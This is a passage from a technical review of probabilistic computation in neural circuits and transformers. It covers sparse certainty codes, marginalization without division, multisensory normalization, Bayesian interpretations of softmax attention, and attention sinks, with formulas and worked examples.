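Latham had left open how a brain could learn the right weights. One possibility is that it learns from errors. Orhan and Ma trained a network on the same sequence of categorization trials that a monkey had received. The two learning curves matched closely, which is unsurprising because the network's learning rate had been fitted to the monkey's curve. It is more informative that the network and the monkey went through the same two strategies in the same order. Their choices were best described at first by a rule in which the category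 boundary depended on the square of the noise, and later by a linear rule. Human volunteers learned faster than the networks, perhaps because they had been shown examples of each category beforehand.

### Certainty encoded in sparseness

In a linear PPC, more activity means more certainty. Orhan and Ma found a different code in the hidden layers of several trained networks, including the one for coordinate changes. As the input gain rose, fewer hidden units were active, but the active ones responded more strongly, and the average activity stayed about the same.

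This happens because the output unit adds the weighted hidden activity. If all hidden activity grew with contrast, the reported position would grow too, and a brighter object would seem farther from the centre. The network therefore has to remove the effect of gain before the output. It learns mostly negative input weights and positive biases, so a stronger input pushes more units below their threshold.

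Orhan and Ma's approximate formula assumes that the total input to a hidden unit is Gaussian across units, with mean $g\mu + \mu_b$ and variance $g^2\sigma^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Here $g$ is the gain, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted input at a gain of 1, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are those of the biases. The table's values come from this formula with $\mu = -0.7$ and $\sigma = \mu_b = \sigma_b = 1$.

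| Input gain | Active units | Average response of active units | Average over all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 36% | 2.16 | 0.79 |

In the trained network for coordinate changes, input activity correlated with the sparseness of the hidden layer (0.81) but not significantly with its average activity (0.09). Causal inference showed the opposite pattern, with average activity increasing with certainty. In that task, the quantity that determines the answer grows with gain, so the network does not need to remove gain.

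The sparse code depends on the output not performing a division. When Orhan and Ma used an output that divides by the total activity of the hidden layer, the networks encoded precision in average activity, approximately as in a linear PPC. The hidden layer can keep the gain and use it to represent certainty if the output performs the division; otherwise it has to cancel the gain and represent certainty in some other way.

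In areas close to the behavioural output, the sparse code predicts that higher contrast makes population activity sparser and tuning curves narrower, whereas a linear PPC needs tuning curves that keep their shape. Orhan and Ma point to sharpening in several cortical motion areas, which fits their prediction but does not show that later areas decode certainty from sparseness.

### Approximating the quotient

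Defenders of the division theory can reply that a trained network still computes a quotient, only without a unit dedicated to it. For the coordinate change, the output precision is $ab/(a+b)$ when the input precisions are $a$ and $b$. A rough approximation without any division is the smallest of five weighted sums:

$$a, \qquad b, \qquad \frac{a+b}{4}, \qquad \frac{a+4b}{9}, \qquad \frac{4a+b}{9}$$

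The fractions are fixed weights, so the network never divides by a signal. ReLUs can find the smaller of two numbers, since $\min(x,y) = x - \max(0, x-y)$, and a few layers of them can find the smallest of five sums. With precisions of 4 and 1, the approximation gives 0.89, and the exact value is 0.8. The approximation is never more than 20% too high, and it doubles when both inputs double, as the exact value does. Using more sums would make it more accurate.

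An experimenter recording from such a network would find no neuron that divides, although the precisions encoded by the population would follow the formula closely. Orhan and Ma accept that neural populations encode probability distributions, but they disagree with the assumption that single neurons carry out the same operations as the population as a whole.

*Marginalization in Random Nonlinear Neural Networks* takes the simplification further. Its hidden units have fixed random input weights, and training adjusts only the connections to the output population. For linear coordinate changes, the output represented the correct marginal distribution without significant loss of information, except when the inputs were weak and highly uncertain.

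Orhan and Ma also tested random hidden layers, which did much worse than fully trained ones. In cue combination, the fractional error was above 100%, meaning more than twice the optimal error. The low gains in these tests may account for part of the difference, since the other random networks also failed on weak inputs. A known approximation result suggests another reason. The error of a network with $n$ adjustable hidden units falls in proportion to $1/n$, but with fixed hidden units it may fall only as $1/n^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the problem. With 100 dimensions, halving the error could take $2^{50}$ times as many fixed units. Random networks are practical only when the answer depends on far fewer dimensions than that.

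### When fixed linear weights are enough

When a person walks past a moving car, the motion on the retina comes partly from the walking and partly from the car. To judge their heading, the direction they are moving in, the walker has to marginalize over the car's motion. In *A simple approach to ignoring irrelevant variables by population decoding*, Kim, Pitkow and colleagues (2016) simulated neurons that respond both to visual motion and to signals from the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear. Congruent cells prefer the same heading in both senses, and opposite cells have mismatched preferences. Opposite cells are poorly suited to combining two cues about one heading, yet they are about as common as congruent cells in the macaque area MSTd, which receives both kinds of signal.

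Kim and colleagues found that a linear readout of both cell types, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activity, greatly reduced the heading errors caused by a moving object. They derived the best linear readout and showed that it approximates marginalization. They argue that the brain could learn the weights by simple reinforcement.

An invented example shows how opposite cells help. Suppose the vestibular signal $u$ gives the heading with a noise variance of 4, and the visual signal $v$ gives it with a variance of 1. A moving object shifts the visual signal by a random amount with mean zero and variance 15. Marginalizing over the object's motion adds the two visual variances, for a total of 16. The best estimate of heading is then $0.8u + 0.2v$. If congruent cells respond to $u+v$ and opposite cells to $u-v$, we can write this estimate as

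$$0.8u + 0.2v = 0.5(u+v) + 0.3(u-v)$$

Opposite cells measure the conflict between the senses, which the readout uses to correct the estimate.

| Readout | Vestibular weight | Visual weight | Typical heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate that assumes no object motion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2° |
| Congruent cells only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2° |
| Both cell types | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8° |

The readout in this example can marginalize without division because the variances never change. If $a$ is the precision of the visual signal and $q$ is the precision of the object's motion, marginalizing multiplies $a$ by $q/(q+a)$, the same factor as in tracking a moving object. With $a = 1$ and $q = 1/15$, the factor is 1/16 on every trial, and learning can build it into the weights. If fog made the visual signal less reliable on some trials, the factor would have to change between trials, and fixed weights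 would no longer be optimal.

Variation in the irrelevant motion also affects how experimenters should interpret correlations between neurons. *A simple approach to ignoring irrelevant variables by population decoding* shows that when object motion varies between trials, neurons fluctuate together, and the resulting correlations can be much larger than those from internal noise. A decoder that treated these fluctuations as independent noise would underestimate how much error they could cause in its estimates.

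Recordings show that neurons carry information in a form that a linear readout can use. *A neural mechanism for detecting object motion during self-motion* reports recordings from 123 neurons in the motion area MT while two macaques detected object motion as a platform moved them from side to side. A linear decoder trained on these responses reproduced the main findings. Because the researchers fitted the decoder's weights, its success does not show that the brain uses a linear readout.

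Some marginalizations require a nonlinear readout. According to Yang, Walker and colleagues, in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, nuisance variables generally turn the neurons' activity into a nonlinear code for the variable of interest. Suppose a cell's activity rises by 1 when an edge's light side is on the left and falls by 1 when it is on the right. If both versions are equally common, the average change is zero, the same as with no edge. A weighted sum of the changes therefore cannot detect the edge reliably, but a sum of their squares can.

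Estimating heading may also require more than fixed weights. In *Causal inference accounts for heading perception in the presence of object motion*, Dokka, Park and colleagues (2019) explain heading judgments with a model observer that infers what caused the motion on the retina. This observer discounts motion more when it probably comes from an independently moving object, whereas a fixed linear readout always discounts it by the same factor.

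### Normalization in multisensory neurons

Division is common in the cortex even if marginalization doesn't require it. *A normalization model of multisensory integration* (Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2011) uses it to explain how neurons combine two senses. Each model neuron adds its inputs with fixed weights, $E = d_1 I_1 + d_2 I_2$. The model then converts $E$ into a response with the standard formula for divisive normalization, except that the divisor contains the average over the pool instead of the sum.

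The model explains why two weak stimuli strengthen each other more than two strong ones do. With $n = 2$ and equal weak inputs, the response to both is about twice the sum of the separate responses, because $(1+1)^2 = 4$ and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. With strong inputs, the divisor grows and the advantage disappears. With similar settings, the model matched earlier recordings from the cat superior colliculus, a midbrain area that combines vision and hearing. It also reproduced most of the pattern in recordings from a macaque parietal area that combines vision and touch.

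A more specific sign of normalization is an input that excites a neuron by itself but suppresses its response to a preferred input. In an example with two neurons, $n = 2$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, the first neuron has weights 1 and 0.25, the second has weights 0.25 and 1, and each input has strength 2. The first neuron's response is 1.28 to its preferred input alone, 0.08 to the other input alone, and 0.86 to both together. The other input adds little to the first neuron's own drive but strongly excites the second neuron, which raises the divisor. Ohshiro and colleagues found no such suppression in alternative models without normalization.

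Normalization also accounts for a change in how neurons in area MSTd weight visual and vestibular motion. Their response to both together is roughly a weighted sum of their responses to each alone, and the weights change with the reliability of the visual cue. Without normalization, this would suggest that the synapses change rapidly. In the model, the synaptic weights stay fixed, and the division makes them appear to change.

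These recordings are good evidence for division, but they don't show that the division marginalizes. When two senses provide cues to the same heading, the brain has to combine them, which a linear PPC can do by adding spikes. The responses also saturate, unlike those in the formula for marginalization. Doubling both inputs in the example raises the response only from 0.86 to 0.96, whereas the encoded precision should double. An experiment could test for marginalization by varying the reliability of a nuisance variable, such as eye position, and checking whether the precision encoded by the whole population changes as the formula predicts.

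### Recovering the computation from recordings

For problems with many variables, Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Inference*, developed a method for finding such computations in population activity. It builds on a proposal by Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *Inference in the brain*, that the brain performs probabilistic inference by passing messages between overlapping populations. The method describes each variable $i$ by a few numbers $x_i$, which the neurons encode jointly. At every time step, variable $j$ sends variable $i$ the message

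$$m_{j\to i} = \mathcal M(x_j, x_i, J_{ij})$$

where $J_{ij}$ describes how the two variables depend on each other. Each variable then combines its incoming messages with its own sensory input and updates its numbers. The function $\mathcal M$ is the same for every pair. From the sensory inputs and the recorded activity, the method estimates the variables, their connections and $\mathcal M$ all at once, by maximum likelihood.

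The recovered function could show whether a circuit marginalizes. In the coordinate change with precisions of 4 and 1, exact marginalization gives a precision of 0.8. Mean-field inference, a simpler message-passing algorithm, treats the variables as independent and gives 4, as a plug-in estimate does. The two algorithms therefore have different message functions, even though both converge to the correct mean.

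Vasudeva Raju and colleagues tested the method on a simulated brain that performed approximate inference. They recovered the variables, their encoding and the message function from the brain's noisy activity. Certain joint changes to the message function and the connections leave the predicted activity the same, so the data determine the solution only up to those changes. Recovery also depends on one function applying throughout the graph. If every connection had a different function, the data could not identify any of them.

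## Softmax attention as a posterior over which context token is relevant

A transformer's code defines the attention weights but doesn't determine whether they represent probabilities. The weights are a posterior only under a suitable model of how queries are generated.

### Bayes' rule with one relevant token

Suppose that exactly one context token is the source of the information that the current token needs. In a sentence about a scientist who put a sample in the refrigerator because "it" needed cooling, the source for "it" is probably "sample" and possibly "refrigerator". Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, uses this example to introduce an unobserved variable $J$, the position of the source. Let $\pi_j$ be the prior probability that token $j$ is the source, and let $\ell_j$ be the likelihood, the probability density of the query $q$ if it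 is. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(J=j \mid q) = \frac{\pi_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i} = \frac{e^{\log \pi_j + \log \ell_j}}{\sum_i e^{\log \pi_i + \log \ell_i}}$$

The right-hand side is a softmax, so attention weights are posterior probabilities whenever each score equals the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant shared by all scores.

The values need an assumption too. Let $Y$ be the information that the current token needs, and suppose that $Y$ averages $v_j$ when token $j$ is the source, whatever the query. The posterior mean of $Y$ is then

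$$\mathbb E[Y \mid q] = \sum_j P(J=j \mid q)\,v_j$$

which is the output of attention. No other estimate of $Y$ has a lower expected squared error.

In this reading, the softmax's division is the last step of Bayes' rule, and the weighted sum of values marginalizes over which token is relevant. A plug-in estimate would instead copy the value of the most probable token and ignore the rest. Attention can marginalize with a plain sum because its weights are ordinary probabilities, whereas a linear PPC needs a division because its spikes encode log probabilities.

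### Gaussian noise around each key

The dot product in the scores requires a particular likelihood. Chedid follows earlier work by Gabbur and colleagues in assuming that the query is a noisy copy of the source's key, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each component. Expanding the squared distance between query and key gives

$$\log \ell_j = -\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const} = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}$$

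The squared length of the query is the same for every token, so it is part of the constant. Two differences from the attention formula remain. Attention divides the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the noise variance has to equal $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for 64-dimensional keys. Attention also has no penalty for long keys, so the highest score need not go to the nearest key. In one dimension, a query of 1 matches a key of 1 perfectly but has a larger dot product with a key of 3.

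If all keys have the same length, the penalty is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, so a uniform prior gives standard attention. Otherwise the prior has to cancel it:

$$\pi_j \propto e^{\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Tokens with longer keys must then have a higher prior probability of being the source. With $\sigma^2 = 8$, a token whose key has squared length 80 must have 2.7 times the prior probability of one whose key has squared length 64.

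Such a prior exists for any finite set of keys, so Chedid's result covers every attention head, including one with random weights. It therefore isn't evidence that a particular trained head performs inference. For a head to do so, the prior and the noise would have to match the data, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Vaswani and colleagues assumed query and key components with variance 1 when they chose the scaling factor. With 64 dimensions, the squared distance between an unrelated query and key of that kind is only about 128, whereas under the Gaussian model the squared distance between a query and its own source is about 512.

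### Normalizing queries and keys

The key-length condition holds if the network rescales all keys to the same length. In *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) rescale queries and keys to length 1. The squared distance between them is then $2 - 2\,q\cdot k$, so exponentiating the dot product gives the same weights as a Gaussian around each key, and the prior can be uniform.

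The Gaussian no longer fits perfectly, because its noise would push queries off the sphere. The von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,q\cdot k}$, avoids this problem and leads to the same softmax. A larger $\kappa$ means less noise.

Normalization does not determine the noise variance. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so with 64 features, dividing by √64 = 8 leaves scores between −0.125 and 0.125. No weight could then be more than about 1.28 times another, so the network would need a separate multiplier to concentrate on any token. RMSNorm gives the vectors length 8, so the scores can range from −8 to 8. Learned gains after the normalization can make the key lengths unequal again. The key matrix can also do this if the network normalizes only the residual stream before the layer, because the matrix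 stretches some directions more than others.

### Scale as precision

Under the Gaussian model, with keys of equal length and a uniform prior, multiplying all the scores by a constant is equivalent to changing the query's precision, $1/\sigma^2$. The table shows this for three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 10, 20 and 40.

| Noise variance | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
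| Half the original | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 11.6 |
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 15.1 |
| Twice the original | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 18.7 |

As the query becomes more precise, the output approaches 10, which is both the value of the best match and the plug-in estimate. It approaches 23.3, the plain average of the three values, when the query is very noisy.

A non-uniform prior breaks this equivalence, because noise in the query should weaken the evidence but not the prior. Suppose the scores 2, 1 and 0 are sums of the log priors 1, 0 and 0 and the log likelihoods 1, 1 and 0. Doubling the noise variance should halve only the log likelihoods, which gives weights of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Halving the whole score instead gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, as if the observer had also become less sure of the prior.

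The noise variance can differ between queries. Doubling a query's length doubles all its scores, so a network could encode a query's precision in its length, much as a linear PPC encodes certainty in its gain. Normalizing the queries removes this option.

### A posterior over connections

Singh and Buckley derive the same softmax without a noise model. They treat queries and keys as observed nodes in a graph and the connections between them as unknown. Each query connects to exactly one key, with a uniform prior over the keys. The joint probability of the nodes and connections contains a factor $e^{s_j}$ for each connection between a query and a key $j$, where $s_j$ is their attention score. Given the nodes, the posterior over a query's connection is the softmax of its scores, and attention averages the values over that posterior.

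If each of ten queries connects to one of ten keys, there are $10^{10}$ possible sets of connections. Because each query's connection is independent of the others, ten separate softmaxes over ten keys replace the sum over all these sets. The prior over connections can also represent other parts of a transformer. For example, the mask that hides later tokens gives connections to them a prior probability of zero.

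Singh and Buckley regard mixtures of Gaussians as a special case that covers attention from one set of tokens to another but not self-attention, in which the same tokens supply both queries and keys. For a single query with fixed keys, however, the two models can coincide. If the query node has its own factor $e^{-\lVert q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, a query connected to key $j$ has a Gaussian distribution around $k_j$. Integrating over all possible queries then gives that connection a total weight proportional to $e^{\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is the prior that Chedid needs to cancel the key-length penalty. The connections are therefore equally probable only before the keys are known.

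Singh and Buckley also apply the graph model to predictive coding, a theory in which neurons signal the difference between their input and a prediction of it. If a neuron's connections are uncertain, the derivation produces a softmax that weights its incoming errors against one another. They propose this as a theoretical link to neuroscience and do not test it on neural recordings.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (Shim, 2022) treats the query as the parameter of a distribution over the keys, rather than as data. Key $k_j$ has probability proportional to $e^{q\cdot k_j}$. The average key under this distribution is the gradient, with respect to the query, of the log of the softmax's divisor, so adding it to the query is a gradient ascent step on that function. Shim acknowledges that this account initially ignores the learned weight matrices, which are the only parameters an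 attention layer has.

### When no context token is the source

The assumption of a single source seems too strict for most uses of attention. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies a problem where this assumption is false but softmax attention can still give the Bayes-optimal answer. Each prompt contains $L$ clean vectors drawn from an unknown distribution, followed by a new vector from the same distribution with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_Z^2$ added. The network has to recover the new vector as it was before the noise was added, and this vector is not among the context tokens. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the posterior mean given the true distribution.

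The context tokens can stand in for that distribution. Averaging over many samples approximates an integral over the distribution, so each token $x_t$ should receive a weight proportional to the likelihood of the noisy vector $\tilde x$ if $x_t$ were the clean one. After dropping factors that all tokens share, the weight is

$$w_t \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\tilde x\cdot x_t}{\sigma_Z^2} - \frac{\lVert x_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_Z^2}\Big)$$

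If all the vectors lie on a sphere around the origin, the length term cancels and a softmax remains. Smart and colleagues prove that softmax attention then converges to the Bayes-optimal answer as the context grows. The optimal network leaves the values unchanged and multiplies the dot products by $1/\sigma_Z^2$, the precision of the noise. The noise level was the same in all prompts of a task, so training could build this multiplier into the weights.

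They then trained one-layer networks on three versions of the problem, with 16-dimensional vectors, 500 context tokens per prompt and 800 training prompts. The networks had a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. In every case, training from random weights produced matrices close to multiples of the identity, the form the theory predicts.

For vectors on spheres of radius 1, with a noise variance of 0.1, the error came close to the theoretical minimum. The learned multipliers differed somewhat from the predicted 10 for the scores and 1 for the values. Many other pairs with a similar product gave almost the same error, so the task did not determine the multipliers precisely.

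The softmax formula is not exact for clusters of non-zero width. Smart and colleagues used eight Gaussian clusters with variance 0.02 and centres on the unit sphere. With noise variance 0.1, the exact answer is

$$0.17\,\tilde x + 0.83\sum_a p_a\,\mu_a$$

where $\mu_a$ is the centre of cluster $a$ and $p_a$ is a softmax over clusters, with dot products multiplied by 8.3. Attention over the context provides only the second kind of term, and it averages over scattered samples of unequal length instead of the centres. A residual connection could supply a multiple of $\tilde x$, but these networks had none. The trained network settled on a score multiplier of about 5.1. Its value multiplier was close to 1, and its solution still lay in the low-error region that the theory predicts.

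In the third version, the vectors filled a random eight-dimensional subspace, with variance 2 in each direction of the subspace and noise variance 1. The exact answer is the noisy vector's projection onto the subspace, multiplied by two thirds. This is linear, and attention without a softmax can learn it from long contexts. The softmax is almost linear for small scores, so the softmax network performed about as well by keeping its scores small, with a multiplier of 0.19, and multiplying the values by 1.6 to compensate.

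A nearly optimal output doesn't show that a network's attention weights are posterior probabilities. Posterior weights over the samples would use a score multiplier of 1 and include the length penalty. This network's weights were much flatter and had no length penalty, yet its output was nearly optimal.

Repeating the attention step can make the estimate worse. Smart and colleagues show that one step of attention equals one step of gradient descent on the energy function of an associative memory, a network that normally repeats its updates until it settles on a stored pattern. In a two-dimensional example with strong noise, repetition moved the estimate towards a point that did not depend on the query. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood describes the original noisy vector, so it does not apply to an estimate that has already used the context. The odour network also repeats its updates, but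 each update uses the original spikes.

### A posterior over hidden causes

Sometimes the relevant unknown is not a token or a clean version of one, but a rule that generated the whole context. After "Cats are animals, pineapples are plants, mushrooms are", a reader infers that the rule is biological classification and expects "fungi". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, call the rule a hidden concept, $z$. The correct prediction averages over all possible concepts:

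$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \int p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, z)\;p(z \mid \text{context})\,dz$$

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly pretrained language model performs it if its training texts come from such concepts. The proof does not depend on the architecture, because any perfectly trained network outputs the left-hand side of the equation, which equals the average on the right.

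Model averaging also limits how much a predictor loses by not knowing the concept. With $N$ equally probable concepts, the average log loss over $t$ examples exceeds that of the best single concept by at most $\log(N)/t$. For 1,000 concepts, this bound is 0.35 nats (natural-log units) per example after 20 examples and 0.035 after 200. For a real model, pretraining error adds to this bound.

To connect model averaging with attention, both groups use a special case in which the concept is an unknown linear map from features of the keys to the values, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. The posterior mean for a new query is again a weighted sum of values, but the weights are

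$$\mathbf w = (\mathbf K + \lambda \mathbf I)^{-1}\,\mathbf k(q)$$

The vector $\mathbf k(q)$ contains the similarity of the query to each key, the matrix $\mathbf K$ contains the similarities between keys, and $\lambda$ reflects the noise. Softmax attention uses the same similarities but divides them by their sum instead of multiplying them by an inverse matrix.

The difference matters when the context contains repeated tokens. Suppose two tokens have identical keys and the value 0, while a third has a different key and the value 10. The query has similarity 0.6 to all three keys, the two distinct keys have similarity 0.2 to each other, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

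| Method | Weight of each repeated token | Weight of the third token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Exact average over linear maps | 0.24 | 0.46 | 4.6 |

The exact calculation gives the two repeated tokens together about as much weight as the third token alone, because a second example at the same key adds little information about the map. Its weights add up to only 0.94, which pulls the output slightly towards the prior mean of zero. Softmax counts every token separately, which would be correct if the unknown were which of the three tokens is the source, rather than the map, since two of the three candidates have the value 0.

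In the limit of very long contexts, the outputs of the two methods agree up to a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved this for models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, and Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a version for models that predict the next token. Both proofs assume that queries, keys and values have unit length and that key–value pairs are drawn independently from one distribution.

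The 2022 proof also assumes that the softmax's implicit estimate of how values depend on keys converges to the true relationship. This generally fails when the score scale is fixed, because the neighbourhood of keys that attention averages over does not shrink as the context grows. For the estimate to converge, the scale would have to grow with context length. The proof therefore shows that attention approximates model averaging under certain conditions, which ordinary text does not meet because neighbouring words depend strongly on one another.

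### Three distributions in one prediction

In discussions of attention, it is easy to confuse a posterior over context tokens, a posterior over hidden causes and the distribution over the next token. An example from Chedid distinguishes them. A sequence of As and Bs comes from one of two sources, which are equally probable at the start. The first produces A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. After AAB, the posterior probabilities of the two sources are 0.8 and 0.2, so the next symbol is A with probability $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$.

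A simple transformer could make this prediction with a head that attends equally to all three tokens, with value 1 for A and −1 for B. The head's output is 1/3. Multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the surplus of As over Bs, $s = 1$. A feed-forward layer could then compute the posterior probability of the first source, $4^s/(1+4^s) = 0.8$, and use it to compute the prediction.

| Distribution | Over | After AAB |
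|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Context tokens | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Posterior over hidden causes | The two sources | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Output distribution | The next symbol, A or B | 0.68, 0.32 |

The prediction is exactly Bayesian, but the attention weights only help to count and are not a posterior over anything of interest. Even correct posterior weights over tokens would not guarantee a correct prediction, because the network still has to turn an average of values into probabilities.

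Chedid shows that this last step is exact in one special case, when each value vector is itself the distribution over next tokens given that its token is the source. Attention's output is then the correct mixture, and no further computation is needed. For example, source distributions of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.75 and 0.25 give (0.65, 0.15, 0.20).

In a real transformer, nonlinear steps follow the averaging, including the final softmax over logits. Suppose two equally probable sources imply log odds of 4 and 0 for some next token, so its probability is 0.98 under one and 0.50 under the other. The Bayesian prediction is the average of these probabilities, 0.74. A network that stores log odds in its values averages those first, gets 2, and predicts 0.88. Later layers could correct the error, but only if they receive more than the average. Adding heads may preserve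 more information, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that this will include what the correction needs.

A summary of the context is enough for prediction if also knowing the full context would not change the next-token distribution. Chedid measures failures of this condition with a decomposition from Silva and colleagues, which divides a model's excess loss into the part due to information missing from the summary and the part due to errors in using the summary. Suppose two equally common contexts have next-token distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but attention produces the same vector for both. The best possible prediction from that vector is (0.5, 0.5), which has an average excess loss of 0.368 nats. If the rest of the network predicts (0.6, 0.4) instead, the excess loss rises by 0.020 nats, and better later layers could remove only this increase.

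### Does attention infer or only look things up?

Coppola (2026) argues in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* that attention uses its softmax to find the right token and copy its content, but performs no inference. In this account, the feed-forward layer computes the posterior and the output softmax generates text. Coppola supports the account with explicit weights for a transformer that runs belief propagation, the message-passing algorithm that Raju and Pitkow adapted for neurons.

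Each token in this construction stands for a node in a graph and stores the probability that some proposition is true. Two attention heads each put nearly all their weight on one neighbouring node, which they identify by its index, and copy its probability into the residual stream. The feed-forward layer then adds the log odds of the two copied probabilities, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and turns the sum into a new probability $p$:

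$$p = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{m_0}{1-m_0} + \log\frac{m_1}{1-m_1}\Big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts log odds back to a probability. It is a softmax over two options, one of which has a score of zero. The formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence about one proposition, which is the binary counterpart of cue combination.

In Coppola's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8 and Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. This makes sense if each person's interest is separate evidence that they date. If dating required both to be interested, and their interest were independent, the probability would be 0.32. Whether the formula gives the right posterior therefore depends on what the stored probabilities mean.

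Coppola used the proof checker Lean to prove that the constructed network computes exact posteriors on graphs without loops. A broader theorem covers every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward layers, whatever its weights. Coppola calls its proof definitional because it constructs the graph from the weights so that belief propagation on the graph matches the network's computation. Coppola argues that the match itself is informative, but the theorem holds equally for random weights, so we cannot infer from it whether a trained network's graph corresponds to anything in the world.

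A small transformer trained on 18,000 random two-variable graphs matched the exact posteriors on 2,000 others with an average error of 0.00075. It used ReLUs instead of sigmoids, and Coppola acknowledges that it may therefore compute the right outputs differently. The experiment also does not show whether its attention softmax looked up tokens or did part of the inference.

Looking up a token is compatible with interpreting attention as a posterior. In Coppola's construction, the index specifies exactly which token is relevant, so the correct posterior puts all its weight there. This is the high-precision limit of the Gaussian model, where the posterior mean and the plug-in estimate coincide. The two accounts differ when the relevant token is uncertain, because a pure lookup should still select one token, while a posterior should spread its weight in proportion to the evidence.

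The denoising networks are a counterexample to the claim that attention only looks things up. They have no feed-forward layer, so their nearly optimal estimates come from attention alone. The AAB example fits Coppola's account better, because attention gathers the evidence and later layers do the inference. Whether a given head in a large language model does inference or only looks things up depends on what it has learned, which can't be determined from the softmax formula or from a theorem that holds for all weights.

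## Attention weights that do not behave like probabilities

In most trained language models, the first token receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. If attention weights are a posterior over which context token is the source of the needed information, a first token with irrelevant content should receive little weight.

### The first token as an attention sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to run models on text of unlimited length. When they saved memory by keeping the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (roughly the number of equally probable tokens it is in effect choosing between) was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content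 hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

Each attention layer has many heads, which compute separate sets of weights. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in Llama-3-8B had sinks. The figure for Llama-3-8B was still 91% when the text was a string of random tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 78% in the 405-billion version. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and reported further, weaker sinks at other tokens, mostly in the middle layers.

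### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues attributed the large attention weights on the first token to the softmax. The weights must add up to one even when no token matches the query, so some token has to receive the surplus, and the first token is visible to all later ones.

In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it high scores. Its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so this attention adds little to the output. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the unusual key to an early feed-forward layer, which in Llama and Qwen models gives the first token enormous values in a few features. RMSNorm divides by a number that these values dominate, which leaves almost the same vector whatever the token was. Later layers can use this vector like a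 fixed parameter. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cautions against a universal explanation, because each component of the circuit it identifies is missing from some other model that still has sinks.

An attention sink can let a head leave the residual stream almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the opening marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change to the residual stream after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

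Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention must sometimes put nearly all its weight on a token with no content, called an attention sink. In the task, a head must output the average of the preceding content tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If the head gave content tokens noticeable weight at the other positions, it would have to map their values to almost nothing to output zero there, and then it could not return their average at the trigger. Nearly all the weight at those positions must therefore go to the first token, which has no content in this task. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. ReLU attention, which applies a ReLU to each score and does not divide by their sum, can solve the task exactly with no weight on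 the first token.

Barbero and colleagues add a reason for heads to do nothing so often. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the opening marker.

### A "none of these" option

A defender of the posterior reading can treat the sink as an extra hypothesis, that no context token is the source. Bayes' rule then gives

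$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = a_0 v_0 + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

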